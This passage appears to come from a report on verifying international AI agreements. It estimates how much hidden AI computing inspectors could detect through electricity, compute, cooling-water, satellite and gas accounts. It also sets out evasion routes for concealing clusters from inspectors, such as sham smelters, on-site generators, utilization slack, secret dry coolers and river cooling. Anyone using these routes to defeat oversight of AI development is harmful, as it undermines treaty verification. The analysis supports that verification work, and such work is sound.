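Aluminium suits this comparison because physics fixes most of the energy needed to make it. A smelter passes direct current through alumina dissolved in molten salt, and each kilogram of metal requires at least 2,980 ampere-hours of charge. If the cells run at 4.2 volts and 94% of the current produces metal, the energy is 2.98 × 4.2/0.94 = 13.3 kWh per kilogram, or 13.3 MWh per tonne. Rectifiers, pumps and the casting shop might raise that to 14 MWh. A smelter that declares 300,000 tonnes a year should use 4.2 million MWh a year, an average of about 480 MW.

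Actual energy use per tonne varies even when the operator is honest. If the average cell voltage rises by 0.05 volts as linings age, consumption rises by about 5 MW at the same output, as much as nearly 4,000 H100s would use. A one-point fall in current efficiency has about the same effect. These variations limit detection as meter error does in a supply balance. If energy per tonne has a relative standard deviation of v at a plant that draws P megawatts, the smallest extra load inspectors could detect is 3.29 × v × P megawatts. The values of v in the table are illustrative.

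| Declared business | Average power | Assumed variation v | Detectable extra load | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter, compared with its own past | 480 MW | 1% | 15.8 MW | 12,100 |
| Smelter, compared with other smelters | 480 MW | 4% | 63 MW | 48,600 |
| Paper mill, compared with its own past | 60 MW | 3% | 5.9 MW | 4,600 |
| Cold store, compared with its own past | 5 MW | 10% | 1.6 MW | 1,300 |

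Although the smelter has the most predictable process of the three businesses, it could conceal the largest cluster because it uses so much more power. Comparing the smelter with its own past works better than comparing it with other smelters, unless the chips were already running when the record began. Industry averages are easier to obtain, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) has proposed an annual survey of manufacturers' energy use. But an average over many plants would leave inspectors in the situation described in the table's second row.

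A separate meter on the smelting cells would help more. The remaining equipment uses only about 24 MW, so even if its use varied by 10%, the detectable load there would be 7.9 MW, half that for the whole plant.

The operator could also overstate the smelter's output. To cover 15.8 MW, it would have to report about 9,900 tonnes a year of metal it never made and nearly 19,000 tonnes of alumina it never received. Customs and sales records can expose these false reports. They would expose a sham smelter that made no metal even faster, since a 10 MW smelter should ship about 6,300 tonnes a year. A careful evader would therefore pose as a business that has no physical product.

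### How ordinary a large steady load looks

There are many such businesses. In their July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a utility searches its records for high loads that differ little between day and night. A steady 10 MW load is visible in those records but resembles the loads of many other customers. The cryptocurrency mines identified in the United States have an estimated average capacity of 75 MW, so a 10 MW site would be small by comparison.

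The search gets harder at 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten can only estimate that there are between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of that size worldwide, and large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges have similar loads. They find no distinguishing power signature at 100 kW.

Software can narrow the search somewhat. Wang, Han and Wei (2025) cite classifiers in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* that tell data centres from other buildings with an accuracy above 85 to 90%. But as with the models for electricity theft, most of the customers flagged would be false alarms, because unregistered data centres are rare. Small data centres inside larger buildings may have no load curve of their own, because they share a meter with offices or shops.

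Koopmanschap and Barten see power records mainly as a complement to satellite and aerial images. They treat the two as independent, so a building that looks normal from above might still show abnormal consumption. This assumption is reasonable for a cluster in a warehouse, but much less so for one inside a smelter or chemical plant, where heavy consumption and large cooling equipment are both normal. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding its own project would not allow.

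### The energy account of a declared data centre

The most natural cover for hidden computing is other computing. At a declared data centre, the counterpart of tonnage is the list of jobs that the operator says the chips ran:

expected energy = PUE × (sum over jobs of chip-hours × power per chip + idle chip-hours × idle power + other IT equipment).

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power of its IT equipment, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power conversion add 20% to the IT equipment's power.

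A hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. The operator declares 2.0 million chip-hours of work at 1.1 kW per chip and 0.4 million idle chip-hours at 0.4 kW, with each chip's share of its server's power included in both figures. That comes to 2,360 MWh. Network and storage equipment uses another 140 MWh, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 3,000 MWh, or 125 MW on average. The error budget below uses assumed uncertainties.

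| Source of error | Assumed standard error | Effect on the site's power | Share of sigma² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a working chip | 5% | 5.5 MW | 78% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 in the PUE | 2.1 MW | 11% |
| Utilization (share of chip-hours in use) | 2 percentage points | 1.7 MW | 7% |
| Power of an idle chip | 10% | 0.8 MW | 2% |
| Network and storage | 10% | 0.7 MW | 1% |
| Site meter | 0.23% | 0.3 MW | under 1% |
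| Combined | | 6.2 MW | 100% |

The smallest detectable diversion is 20.4 MW, enough for 15,700 undeclared H100s on top of the declared 100,000. The meter's accuracy has little effect on this threshold. Inspectors most need a better estimate of the power a working chip draws, which they could get by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs on metered servers. If that cut the estimate's error to 1%, the threshold would fall to 10.2 MW, and separate meters on the cooling and power equipment could bring it down to about 7.5 MW, or 5,800 H100s.

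The energy account is nearly useless without data from the site. Wang and colleagues give a PUE range from about 1.1 at the largest modern sites to over 2.0 at small ones, and an IT equipment utilization range from below 10% to nearly 100%. Changing the PUE from 1.1 to 2.0 would alone change this site's expected power by 94 MW.

Declared chips that work in secret are harder to detect than extra chips, because they already draw idle power. Putting one to work adds only about 0.84 kW, including cooling. If all of the nearly 17,000 supposedly idle chips were secretly working, the site would draw 14 MW more than expected, and the test would raise an alarm 73% of the time.

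### Compute accounting

An operator might also run a prohibited job under the name of a permitted one. The chips would draw about the same power either way, and the energy account would balance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a stricter check, which they call compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much computing the site did in total and see whether jobs they have verified explain nearly all of it. One version counts the hours that chips were active, for example with electricity meters on each server's power supply, and compares them with

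chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

The weak point of the method is utilization, which here means the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, not the share of time the chip is busy. It ranges from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. A declared training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 7.0 million H100-hours at 40% utilization but 5.6 million at 50%. If inspectors assume 40% and the operator achieves 50%, the operator has 1.4 million chip-hours to spare. The operator could use them to run 2.5 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations, two and a half times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, without the meters showing anything unusual.

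Assuming 50% for everyone closes that gap, but an honest operator who reaches only 40% then has 1.4 million chip-hours to explain. Baker and colleagues would accept a high estimate and offer operators technical help to reach it, possibly with compensation. They note that training runs already commonly achieve about 50%.

A second version estimates the number of operations by multiplying the chips' measured energy by the operations they perform per unit of energy. This ratio depends on number format, data movement, clock speed and temperature, so inspectors would need a model for each type of job. Training programs also repeat some calculations to avoid storing the results, and an operator could pass off secret operations as repeats unless the rules capped the number of repeats. In a third version, inspectors check whether the pattern of power over time fits the declared job.

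Baker and colleagues recommend measuring close to the chips, because every other machine behind the meter adds error. But a meter on a declared server cannot record an undeclared server in the next room. Inspectors would also need the site meter, and Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

### Generation on the customer's own site

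Such generators undermine every account that starts from the grid meter. If a campus declares a load of 100 MW, imports 100 MW and runs another 30 MW of chips from its own turbines, the declared load matches the metered import and the extra 30 MW doesn't show. Data centres already have a great deal of backup capacity. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) reports that 60 data centres in Virginia switched to on-site generators when the grid voltage fluctuated. The eastern US grid and ERCOT have both recorded drops of about 1,500 MW as data centres made this switch. A drop of that size equals the draw of more than a million H100s, but the computers may all have kept running.

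Few data centres use on-site generation as their main source of power. In the United States, about 2,000 MW was operating at four projects in mid-2026, according to the tracking firm Cleanview, including 1,498 MW at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis. Cleanview estimates that the total will reach 2,800 to 3,200 MW by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) also puts on-site gas generation at 2,000 MW, but for the whole world. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) reports that US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20,000 MW. On-site plants could therefore cover at most a tenth of 2023 demand, and less of today's.

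The share of data-centre capacity served by on-site generation is likely to grow quickly. Enverus expects it to reach about 36% of the capacity that the United States adds from 2026 to 2030. Most of this generation is still only planned. Cleanview has identified about 90,000 MW of planned and existing capacity, of which roughly 1,100 MW (1.2%) was under construction. BloombergNEF puts the amount under construction at about 7,500 MW. The two firms differ this much over plants that nobody is hiding, so their lists are a poor basis for an inspectorate's accounts.

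### Can fuel deliveries replace the meter?

Inspectors could instead try to count the fuel a generator needs. The table assumes a diesel generator that produces 4 kWh per litre and road tankers that carry 30,000 litres.

| H100s | Power | Diesel per day | Tanker deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 780,000 litres | 26 a day |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 78,000 litres | 2 or 3 a day |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 7,800 litres | one every 4 days |
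| 100 | 130 kW | 780 litres | one every 5 or 6 weeks |

Neighbours would notice 26 tankers a day, but the smallest training run that the draft treaty prohibits needs just over six tanker loads of fuel in total. An ordinary fuel depot or haulage yard receives that much without attracting attention. This estimate assumes 50% utilization, at which the run needs about 730 MWh, twice as much as at the chips' full rated speed.

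Large sites mostly burn gas delivered by pipeline, and a pipeline is harder to hide than a truck. Cleanview reports that New Mexico held up a 2,450 MW plant meant for one of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate sites by blocking a planned pipeline. Gas generation would be easier to hide at a factory that already uses gas for its furnaces, and inspectors would again have to compare the factory's fuel use with its output.

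Even complete fuel records give a poor estimate of the electricity generated. The gas meter has some error, and converting fuel to electricity depends on the generator's efficiency, which changes with its load and the air temperature. If the efficiency estimate has a standard error of 5%, the smallest detectable diversion at xAI's two sites, running at full capacity, would be 246 MW, enough for 190,000 H100s. Good electricity meters on the same turbines would reduce that threshold to about 11 MW. Fuel records are therefore more useful for finding a generator than for measuring its output, and they are no use for solar panels, a private dam or a reactor that runs for years between refuellings.

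Koopmanschap and Barten call off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to hide at any scale, and they warn that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make it look normal. This seems too pessimistic for large gas plants. ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure* recounts how flights commissioned by civil society groups revealed turbines that xAI was operating without permits near Memphis. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that residents near a Virginia data centre, which has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, compare the sound to jet engines. However, neither company was trying to keep its project secret, and a 1 MW generator is far easier to muffle and roof over than a large plant.

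### Who has to report data-centre power

Compulsory reporting by data centres could shrink the pool of unexplained loads. Once honest operators have registered, any large, flat load without a registration would be worth inspecting. Reporting would not directly expose a data centre posing as a foundry. The European Union has had a binding scheme since 2024. The United States had no standard federal requirement at the start of 2026, but several agencies and grid operators proposed rules that year.

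| Rule | Applies from | H100s at that size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability reporting | 500 kW | 380 | in force |
| EIA's data-centre survey | 1 MW of IT capacity | 770 | proposed |
| PJM's register of large loads | 50 MW | 38,000 | approved |
| NERC's reliability standards | 50 MW, supplied at over 100 kilovolts | 38,000 | proposed |
| MISO's rules for "computational loads" | over 50 MW, including 25 MW of IT | 38,000 | proposed |

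EIA began with voluntary pilots. In March it asked 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, to report on at least one data centre each (EIA, 2026). Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), objected that this covered only a fraction of the country. In an April letter to Warren, EIA (2026) said that the pilots would ask about on-site generation and that it planned a mandatory survey afterwards. On 27 November it proposed a national survey, which it expects to have 1,400 respondents and to begin collecting data in 2027. The notice does not specify whether responses would be compulsory (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). Comments close on 26 January 2027.

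The grid operators' rules are meant to prevent blackouts, so they cover only very large sites. PJM, which serves 13 states, wants to be able to cut registered users' power during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). MISO, its neighbour to the west, set out its definitions in September (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). NERC, the North American reliability organisation, and PJM filed further proposals with federal regulators in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The evidence that the register was approved is a second-hand account from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*).

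None of the thresholds is close to the 21 kW that the draft treaty's 16 H100s draw. The format of the data is also an obstacle. Wang and colleagues criticise the European scheme because operators file periodic totals that nobody links to an electricity meter. They propose that each data centre register its rated IT power, racks, floor area and cooling type when it applies for a grid connection, and link that record to its meter readings. An inspector could use this register for the comparison described above.

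Wang and colleagues concede that this would impose costs on grid operators, and that some data centres may underreport their consumption if nobody verifies it. Companies also regard the details as proprietary. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 large AI data-centre operators in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Maksimov wants Congress to make detailed reporting mandatory, including on-site generation, and proposes that EIA anonymise and aggregate the answers before publication to address the companies' objection. EIA also plans to publish only aggregates. These are suitable for energy planning, but an inspector cannot compare an anonymous total with a particular site's meter.

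Comparing energy with output would be even more intrusive, because it requires production data from factories unrelated to computing. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for AI chips partly because electricity has so many other uses. A government that wanted to hide its own data centre could leave it off the register, so other governments would need direct access to the meters and production records.

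## Cooling water and waste heat as a second measurement of power

A government that controls both the electricity meters and the production records can make them agree, but it still has to remove heat from the building to keep the chips from overheating. Nearly all the power the chips draw becomes heat, so an inspector with a flow meter and two thermometers on the cooling pipes can calculate the power without any electrical reading. These instruments share no current transformer, electrical calibration or billing record with the electricity meter, so an error or a false entry in one measurement does not carry over to the other.

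The heat a site gives off matches the electricity it uses more closely over a day than over an hour, because the building stores some heat. If the pipes and tanks of a 100 MW site hold 1,000 tonnes of water that warms by two degrees, the water absorbs 2.3 MWh. That is 2.3% of the energy the site uses in an hour but only 0.1% of what it uses in a day.

Heat also reveals power that never passed through the grid meter, because chips that run on a site's own turbines need as much cooling as any others. It can also help detect false descriptions of how a site uses its power. A foundry loses much of its heat in hot gas and hot metal, while computers release theirs into lukewarm water or air, so a supposed foundry that steadily rejected 10 MW in lukewarm water would warrant a site visit.

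### The heat balance of a water loop

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes three cooling loops that are common in midsize and large data centres. The first carries heat out of the server racks in air or liquid. The second, usually filled with chilled water, takes the heat to a refrigeration machine called a chiller, and the third takes it from the chiller to a cooling tower or other outdoor equipment. In any loop filled with water,

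heat flow = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise.

The specific heat of water is 4.19 kilojoules, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one kelvin (K), or one degree Celsius. Removing 100 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 K therefore takes 100,000/(4.19 × 10), or about 2,400 kg of water per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in 17 minutes.

A 1% error in the flow causes a 1% error in the heat, and a 0.2 K error in the temperature difference causes a 2% error when the rise is 10 K. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2%. In the table, only the temperature rise varies; the instruments are the same and the site is always 100 MW.

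| Temperature rise | Water flow | Standard error | Detectable diversion | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 K | 4,800 kg/s | 4.1% | 13.6 MW | 10,400 |
| 10 K | 2,400 kg/s | 2.2% | 7.4 MW | 5,700 |
| 15 K | 1,600 kg/s | 1.7% | 5.5 MW | 4,200 |
| 20 K | 1,200 kg/s | 1.4% | 4.7 MW | 3,600 |

An operator could make the measurement worse simply by pumping more water, since the same heat then produces a smaller rise.

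A good electricity meter, with a standard error of 0.23%, is about ten times as accurate as the 10 K loop. If inspectors trusted both and combined them, the heat reading would get about 1% of the weight, so it is useful mainly when they do not trust the electrical readings. On the one-gigawatt campus, an operator could hide 13 MW by overstating consumption in the declared buildings, but those buildings would give off 13 MW less heat than their records implied. If the campus has 20 buildings of 50 MW, each with a heat measurement accurate to 2.2%, inspectors could detect a total shortfall of about 16 MW if the errors are independent and 74 MW if all the buildings share the same error. If the operator attributed all 13 MW to one building, the shortfall there would be more than 11 standard errors.

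Inspectors can remove much of the temperature error by swapping the two thermometers halfway through a measurement. If one reads 0.2 K higher than the other, the swap reverses the error and the average is correct. Inspectors also need a sample of the liquid, because many loops contain antifreeze, and a mixture that is one-third glycol carries roughly a tenth less heat per kilogram and degree than water. An operator who claimed to use such a mixture but used plain water would make 100 MW look like 90 MW.

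The location of the instruments also matters, because the third loop carries heat from the chillers' motors as well as from the computers. If a chiller moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity, 100 MW in the second loop becomes 120 MW in the third. An inspector who compared the wrong loop with the electricity bill would be off by 20 MW, enough to power more than 15,000 H100s.

### Water that evaporates

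Measuring the loop requires access to the pipes. Water bills are easier to obtain, and a cooling tower uses water in rough proportion to the heat it removes. The tower sprays warm water into a stream of air, and the part that evaporates carries heat away. Evaporating a kilogram at about 30 °C takes 2.43 megajoules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so if all the heat leaves by evaporation,

water evaporated = 3.6/2.43 = about 1.5 litres per kWh.

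A 100 MW site would evaporate about 3.6 million litres a day.

The tower has to take in more water than it evaporates, because evaporation leaves salts behind and operators drain some of the water before the salts can clog the equipment. If they let the salts reach four times their concentration in the incoming water, they drain one litre for every three that evaporate, and the intake rises to 2.0 litres per kWh. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same share as an industry average, with US data centres evaporating about 75% of the water they withdraw. An inspector with meters on both the intake and the drain can correct for the drained water by subtracting it from the intake.

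Weather is harder to correct for. Some of the heat leaves by warming the air instead of evaporating water, and that share grows on cold days. If inspectors estimate that evaporation removes 85% of the heat, with a standard error of five percentage points, that alone creates a 6% error in the calculated power. The smallest detectable diversion at a 100 MW site is then nearly 20 MW, enough for about 15,000 H100s. In hot, dry weather the error can go the other way, because some of the water evaporates to cool the incoming air.

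Without a model of the particular site, water use is a very poor indicator of power. The industry's standard measure divides the water a site consumes by the energy its IT equipment uses. eu-LISA's *Energy-Efficient Data Centres*, a factsheet from the EU agency that runs border and police databases, gives an EU average of 0.32 litres per kWh. Individual sites vary widely around an industry threshold of 0.4 litres per kWh, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

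*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives estimates for US climate zones and reports a two-year trial in which the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) added a waterless cooler to an existing system. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) models liquid-cooled AI data centres with evaporative towers. The last column below shows how much computing one million litres of water a day could represent.

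| Data centres | Litres per kWh | IT power at 1 million litres a day |
|---|---|---|
| EU average | 0.32 | 130 MW |
| Hyperscale sites, US climate zones (estimated) | 0.09 to 1.80 | 463 to 23 MW |
| Traditional evaporative systems, US (estimated) | 1.99 to 4.00 | 21 to 10 MW |
| Liquid-cooled with evaporative towers (modelled) | 0.38 to 2.63 | 110 to 16 MW |
| NREL before the trial | 1.27 | 33 MW |
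| NREL with the added cooler | 0.70 | 60 MW |

Figures above 1.5 litres are possible because the towers also remove the heat from chillers and other equipment, whose energy the measure leaves out.

The NREL trial also suggests a way to evade the check. An inspector who knew only the water consumption and kept using the old ratio would have concluded that the load had fallen by 45%. An operator who secretly fitted such a cooler could run 80% more computers on the same water. The change need not be expensive. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites a California case in which switching to dry cooling saved 12.9 million litres a month and raised total costs by only 0.7%.

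Annual water totals are an even worse measure of power. Han and colleagues find that a data centre's highest daily water use is often six times its average, and sometimes more than ten times, because many sites evaporate water only in hot weather. Water use can vary this much even when the electrical load stays the same all year.

Published estimates are little help to inspectors. Masanet shows that differences in method alone can change an estimate of US data-centre water use by a factor of about 24, and notes that many large operators do not disclose figures for individual sites. Under a European Commission regulation, the EU's reporting scheme covers water and reused heat as well as electricity. But the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* reports that only about 36% of the companies concerned took part, and that the foundation knew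 of no penalty for staying out.

### Heat balances at nuclear reactors

Nuclear power plants have used heat balances for decades, and their records show how accurate the method can be. A reactor's neutron detectors respond quickly but drift, so operators calibrate them against the heat transferred to its water. They calculate this thermal power from measurements of the feedwater flow into the steam generators and the temperature and pressure on either side.

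From 1974, US rules required most operators to analyse accidents as if the reactor were running at 102% of its licensed power. *Final Rule* (Travers, 2000), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff paper, reports that a search of the original proceedings found no explanation for the 2% margin. The commission concluded that it had been an allowance for error in measuring power. Most of that error came from the flow meter, a narrowed section of pipe in which the drop in pressure indicates the flow.

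Ultrasonic meters send pulses of sound diagonally through the water in both directions and calculate the speed of the flow from the difference in travel time. In 1999 the NRC allowed the Comanche Peak plant in Texas to raise the power of one reactor by 1% because it used such a meter. The following year the NRC let any operator claim a smaller margin for measurement error if the measurements justified it.

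In *Davis Besse Heat Balance Uncertainty Calculation*, Boman (2007) calculated an uncertainty of 0.369% in the reactor's thermal power at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, to which the flow contributed 0.29%. Engineering test codes usually state uncertainty at 95% confidence, or about two standard errors. If Boman does the same, sigma is less than 0.2%, slightly better than the electricity meter on a large connection. Boman divides the error of the steam thermometers by √2 because there is one on each of two steam lines, which is correct only if their errors are independent.

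A meter's calculated accuracy can also be wrong. In January 2004 the NRC allowed Fort Calhoun in Nebraska to raise its thermal power from 1,500 to 1,524 MW. Westinghouse then warned the owner that the ultrasonic meter might not be accurate enough, and by May the licensed limit was back at 1,500 MW, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

A data centre could not match Davis-Besse's accuracy by installing the same flow meter alone. Each kilogram of feedwater absorbs nearly 2,000 kilojoules as it turns to steam, while a kilogram of water in a cooling loop with a 10 K rise absorbs only 42, so a small temperature error matters far more in the loop. Cutting the flow error from 1% to 0.3% would lower the overall error only from 2.2% to 2.0%. If better thermometers also reduced the temperature error to 0.05 K, the overall error would fall to about 0.6%, and the smallest detectable diversion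 at 100 MW would fall to 1.9 MW, or 1,500 H100s.

Inspectors could test such a system by switching on electric heaters of known power and checking that the heat reading rises by the right amount. Al Anid used immersion heaters in a similar way to calibrate a small Canadian reactor (*The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR*, 2025).

International inspectors already measure heat to check what a site has been doing. A research reactor makes plutonium in proportion to the energy it releases. If it runs on natural uranium, it makes roughly one gram per megawatt-day, so running at 25 MW for a year yields about one significant quantity. The 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a thermohydraulic power monitor that calculates a reactor's total energy output from ultrasonic and temperature sensors on its primary cooling loop. Inspectors compare the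 result with the power the operator declared. The method does not depend on radiation readings, which change when the operator rearranges the core.

The IAEA's unattended instruments record data in tamper-indicating cabinets with their own backup power, and some send encrypted readings to its headquarters. According to the agency's *Verifying the Research* (2019), inspectors use the monitor's estimate of plutonium production to decide how often they need to visit.

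An AI inspectorate could borrow most of this arrangement. Inspectors could use a site's total heat to estimate the most computing it could have done, much as a reactor's total heat is used to estimate the most plutonium it could have made. But the IAEA is looking for a change in one reactor's output, while inspectors at a 100 MW data centre might be looking for an extra 1% in power use.

### What cooling equipment reveals from outside

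Without access to the pipes, an analyst can still count the fans. The research organisation Epoch AI uses satellite images to identify the type of cooling equipment at a data centre, the number of units and the size of their fans. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it then applies a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

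The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. For a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the estimate based on seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

Most estimates are less accurate. Given the product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had other estimates for comparison, the model's figures were 77% to 118% of them, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same cases. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a site's IT power would have to be about 2.4 times the declared figure to give a 95% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

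Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outdoor fans, although a single centre can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

Even a perfect estimate of cooling capacity would give only an upper limit on power use. Builders install enough cooling for the hottest day, usually add spare units and often finish before the chips arrive, so a half-empty hall can look the same as a full one. Each fan in Omaha represents about 15 MW of cooling, enough for more than 11,000 H100s. One spare fan could therefore cool a hidden cluster, and in a satellite image it would look like ordinary spare capacity. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images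 from drones to tell whether a site is operating, but these do not measure the load precisely.

At small sites, the problem is recognising a data centre at all. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the usual equipment of data centres of three sizes with the equipment on other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | How common it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | towers on 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m², and on 43% of larger ones |
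| 1,000 | air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | central chillers on 3% of commercial buildings, with 19% of the floor space |
| 100 | a few packaged air-conditioning units | on 43% of commercial buildings, with 58% of the floor space |

The largest of these clusters would fit into about 2,000 m², and a row of cooling towers next to a building that small is unusual. The smallest fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

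### Dry coolers, district heating and seawater

Dry coolers blow outside air over pipes of warm liquid and evaporate no water, so the water bill can't be used to estimate the load. They suit AI servers that tolerate warm coolant. Masanet calculates that a system supplying liquid at 45 °C could work without a chiller until the outside air reached about 40 °C. Measuring the air is impractical, because carrying away 100 MW with a 10 K rise takes more than 8,000 cubic metres of air per second, spread over hundreds of fans. Inspectors would have to measure the liquid before it reached the coolers, where the heat balance works as well as in any other loop.

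A "closed" liquid loop recirculates its liquid, but the heat still has to pass to something outside, so the loop is less of an obstacle to measurement than its name suggests. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* reports that Meta's Indiana campus, which has closed-loop liquid cooling, will still need 30.3 million litres of water a day when complete. If three-quarters of that water evaporated, and evaporation carried off all the heat, it would remove more than 600 MW.

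Many liquid-cooled servers release some of their heat into the room air. If inspectors measured only the liquid and assumed that it carried 80% of the heat, an error of three percentage points in that share would make their estimate of the total heat wrong by almost 4%. They would do better to measure a loop that collects heat from both the liquid and the air.

Some data centres sell heat to a district network, which pipes it to homes and offices. A 100 MW site that sells 30 MW sends only 70 MW to its own coolers, so inspectors have to include the sale in the balance. The buyer usually has its own heat meter and a financial reason to object if the seller overstates the amount. A heat pump that raises the temperature for the network also adds energy. If it uses 10 MW of electricity to upgrade 30 MW of heat, the buyer receives 40 MW, and inspectors have to subtract the pump's 10 MW from the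 buyer's reading.

Waste heat is easiest to hide in a river or the sea. A facility that pumps in cold water and returns it warmer needs no cooling towers or visible fans and may evaporate almost no water on site. With a 5 K temperature rise, removing 100 MW of heat takes about 4,800 kg of fresh water per second. In a river carrying 500 cubic metres per second, that heat would raise the average temperature downstream by only 0.05 K, too little to distinguish from the effects of weather. Thermal images might show a warm patch near the outlet, but estimating the power from it would be difficult. It is straightforward to calculate the power from the flow and temperature rise measured inside the pipes.

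If inspectors measure the known pipes, an operator would have to remove any hidden heat by another route. Removing the 13 MW of heat from 10,000 undeclared H100s would take about 310 kg of water per second, warmed by 10 K, flowing through a pipe roughly 40 cm across and a return pipe of the same size. These pipes would be much thicker than the 33,000-volt cable supplying the chips, which could be no thicker than an arm.

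## Lost and unaccounted-for natural gas

Measuring the heat in a cooling loop gives inspectors an independent check on one site's electricity meter. Scientists can make a similar check on the gas supply of a whole city, because escaping gas leaves methane in the air. Gas companies have kept energy balances for decades, so scientists can compare these with a measurement that doesn't use the companies' meters.

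### What the residual contains

For a company that distributes gas to homes and businesses,

lost and unaccounted-for gas = receipts − deliveries − own use − known releases.

Own use is gas the company itself burns. Known releases are gas that workers vent during repairs, plus an estimate for leaks the company has already found. Companies differ in which items they subtract. ICF International's *Lost and Unaccounted for Gas* (2014), a study for the Massachusetts utility regulator, counts own use as part of the residual. It lists 12 components, and the largest are own use, meter bias, billing dates and leaks.

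Much of the measurement error comes from converting volume into quantity. Gas expands when it warms and contracts under pressure, so companies convert readings to standard conditions, which in the United States are 60 °F (15.6 °C) and 14.73 pounds per square inch:

standard volume = metered volume × (pressure/14.73) × (288.7/temperature in kelvin).

At 5 °C, a cubic metre holds 3.8% more gas than at the standard temperature, and a meter that ignores temperature doesn't record the extra gas. According to the US pipeline safety regulator PHMSA's *Report on lost and unaccounted for natural gas metrics* (2017), only some household meters compensate for temperature, and not precisely. Companies generally assume the pressure at a home instead of measuring it. If the valve that controls the pressure drifts by 0.1 pounds per square inch, the reading is off by 0.7%.

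The pipes also store gas. A network with 1,000 km of pipe 30 cm wide has a volume of about 70,000 cubic metres, and raising its pressure by one atmosphere adds roughly that much gas at standard conditions. If the company delivers a million cubic metres a day, the added gas equals 7% of one day's deliveries but only 0.02% of a year's.

Billing dates can distort even annual figures. Suppose customers' last readings are on average two weeks old on 31 December. Gas receipts then include those two weeks, but recorded deliveries do not. The same lag at the start of the year cancels this only if both Decembers were equally cold. If the two weeks normally account for 6% of the year's gas and a cold spell at the end of the year raises that by a fifth, 1.2% of the year's gas seems to be missing. PHMSA therefore asks for figures for years ending on 30 June, when homes use little gas.

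Undetected leaks and theft make up the rest. They can only raise the residual, but the other errors can raise or lower it. It turns negative if a company overcorrects for temperature or overestimates its known releases. In 2017 PHMSA still told companies to report a negative result as zero, though it intended to propose a change. Reporting zeros biases the average upward. If a group of companies lost no gas and had errors with a standard deviation of 1%, replacing the negative results with zeros would give the group an average loss of 0.4%.

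### The American figures

EIA's *Natural gas losses and unaccounted for volumes by state, 2024* separates known losses from the unaccounted-for remainder. These are some of its entries, in millions of cubic feet.

| Area | Known losses | Unaccounted for | Both, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 151,371 | 362,816 | 1.6% |
| California | 9,496 | 274,520 | 14.6% |
| Washington state | 2,412 | 35,865 | 10.6% |
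| Pennsylvania | 5,286 | 17,788 | 1.2% |
| District of Columbia | 1,432 | 0 | 5.5% |
| Texas | 16,793 | −33,561 | −0.3% |
| Massachusetts | 5,945 | −9,535 | −0.9% |

The unaccounted-for gas alone is 1.1% of national consumption. Generators with 40% efficiency would produce about 5,000 MW from it all year, enough to power nearly 4 million H100s.

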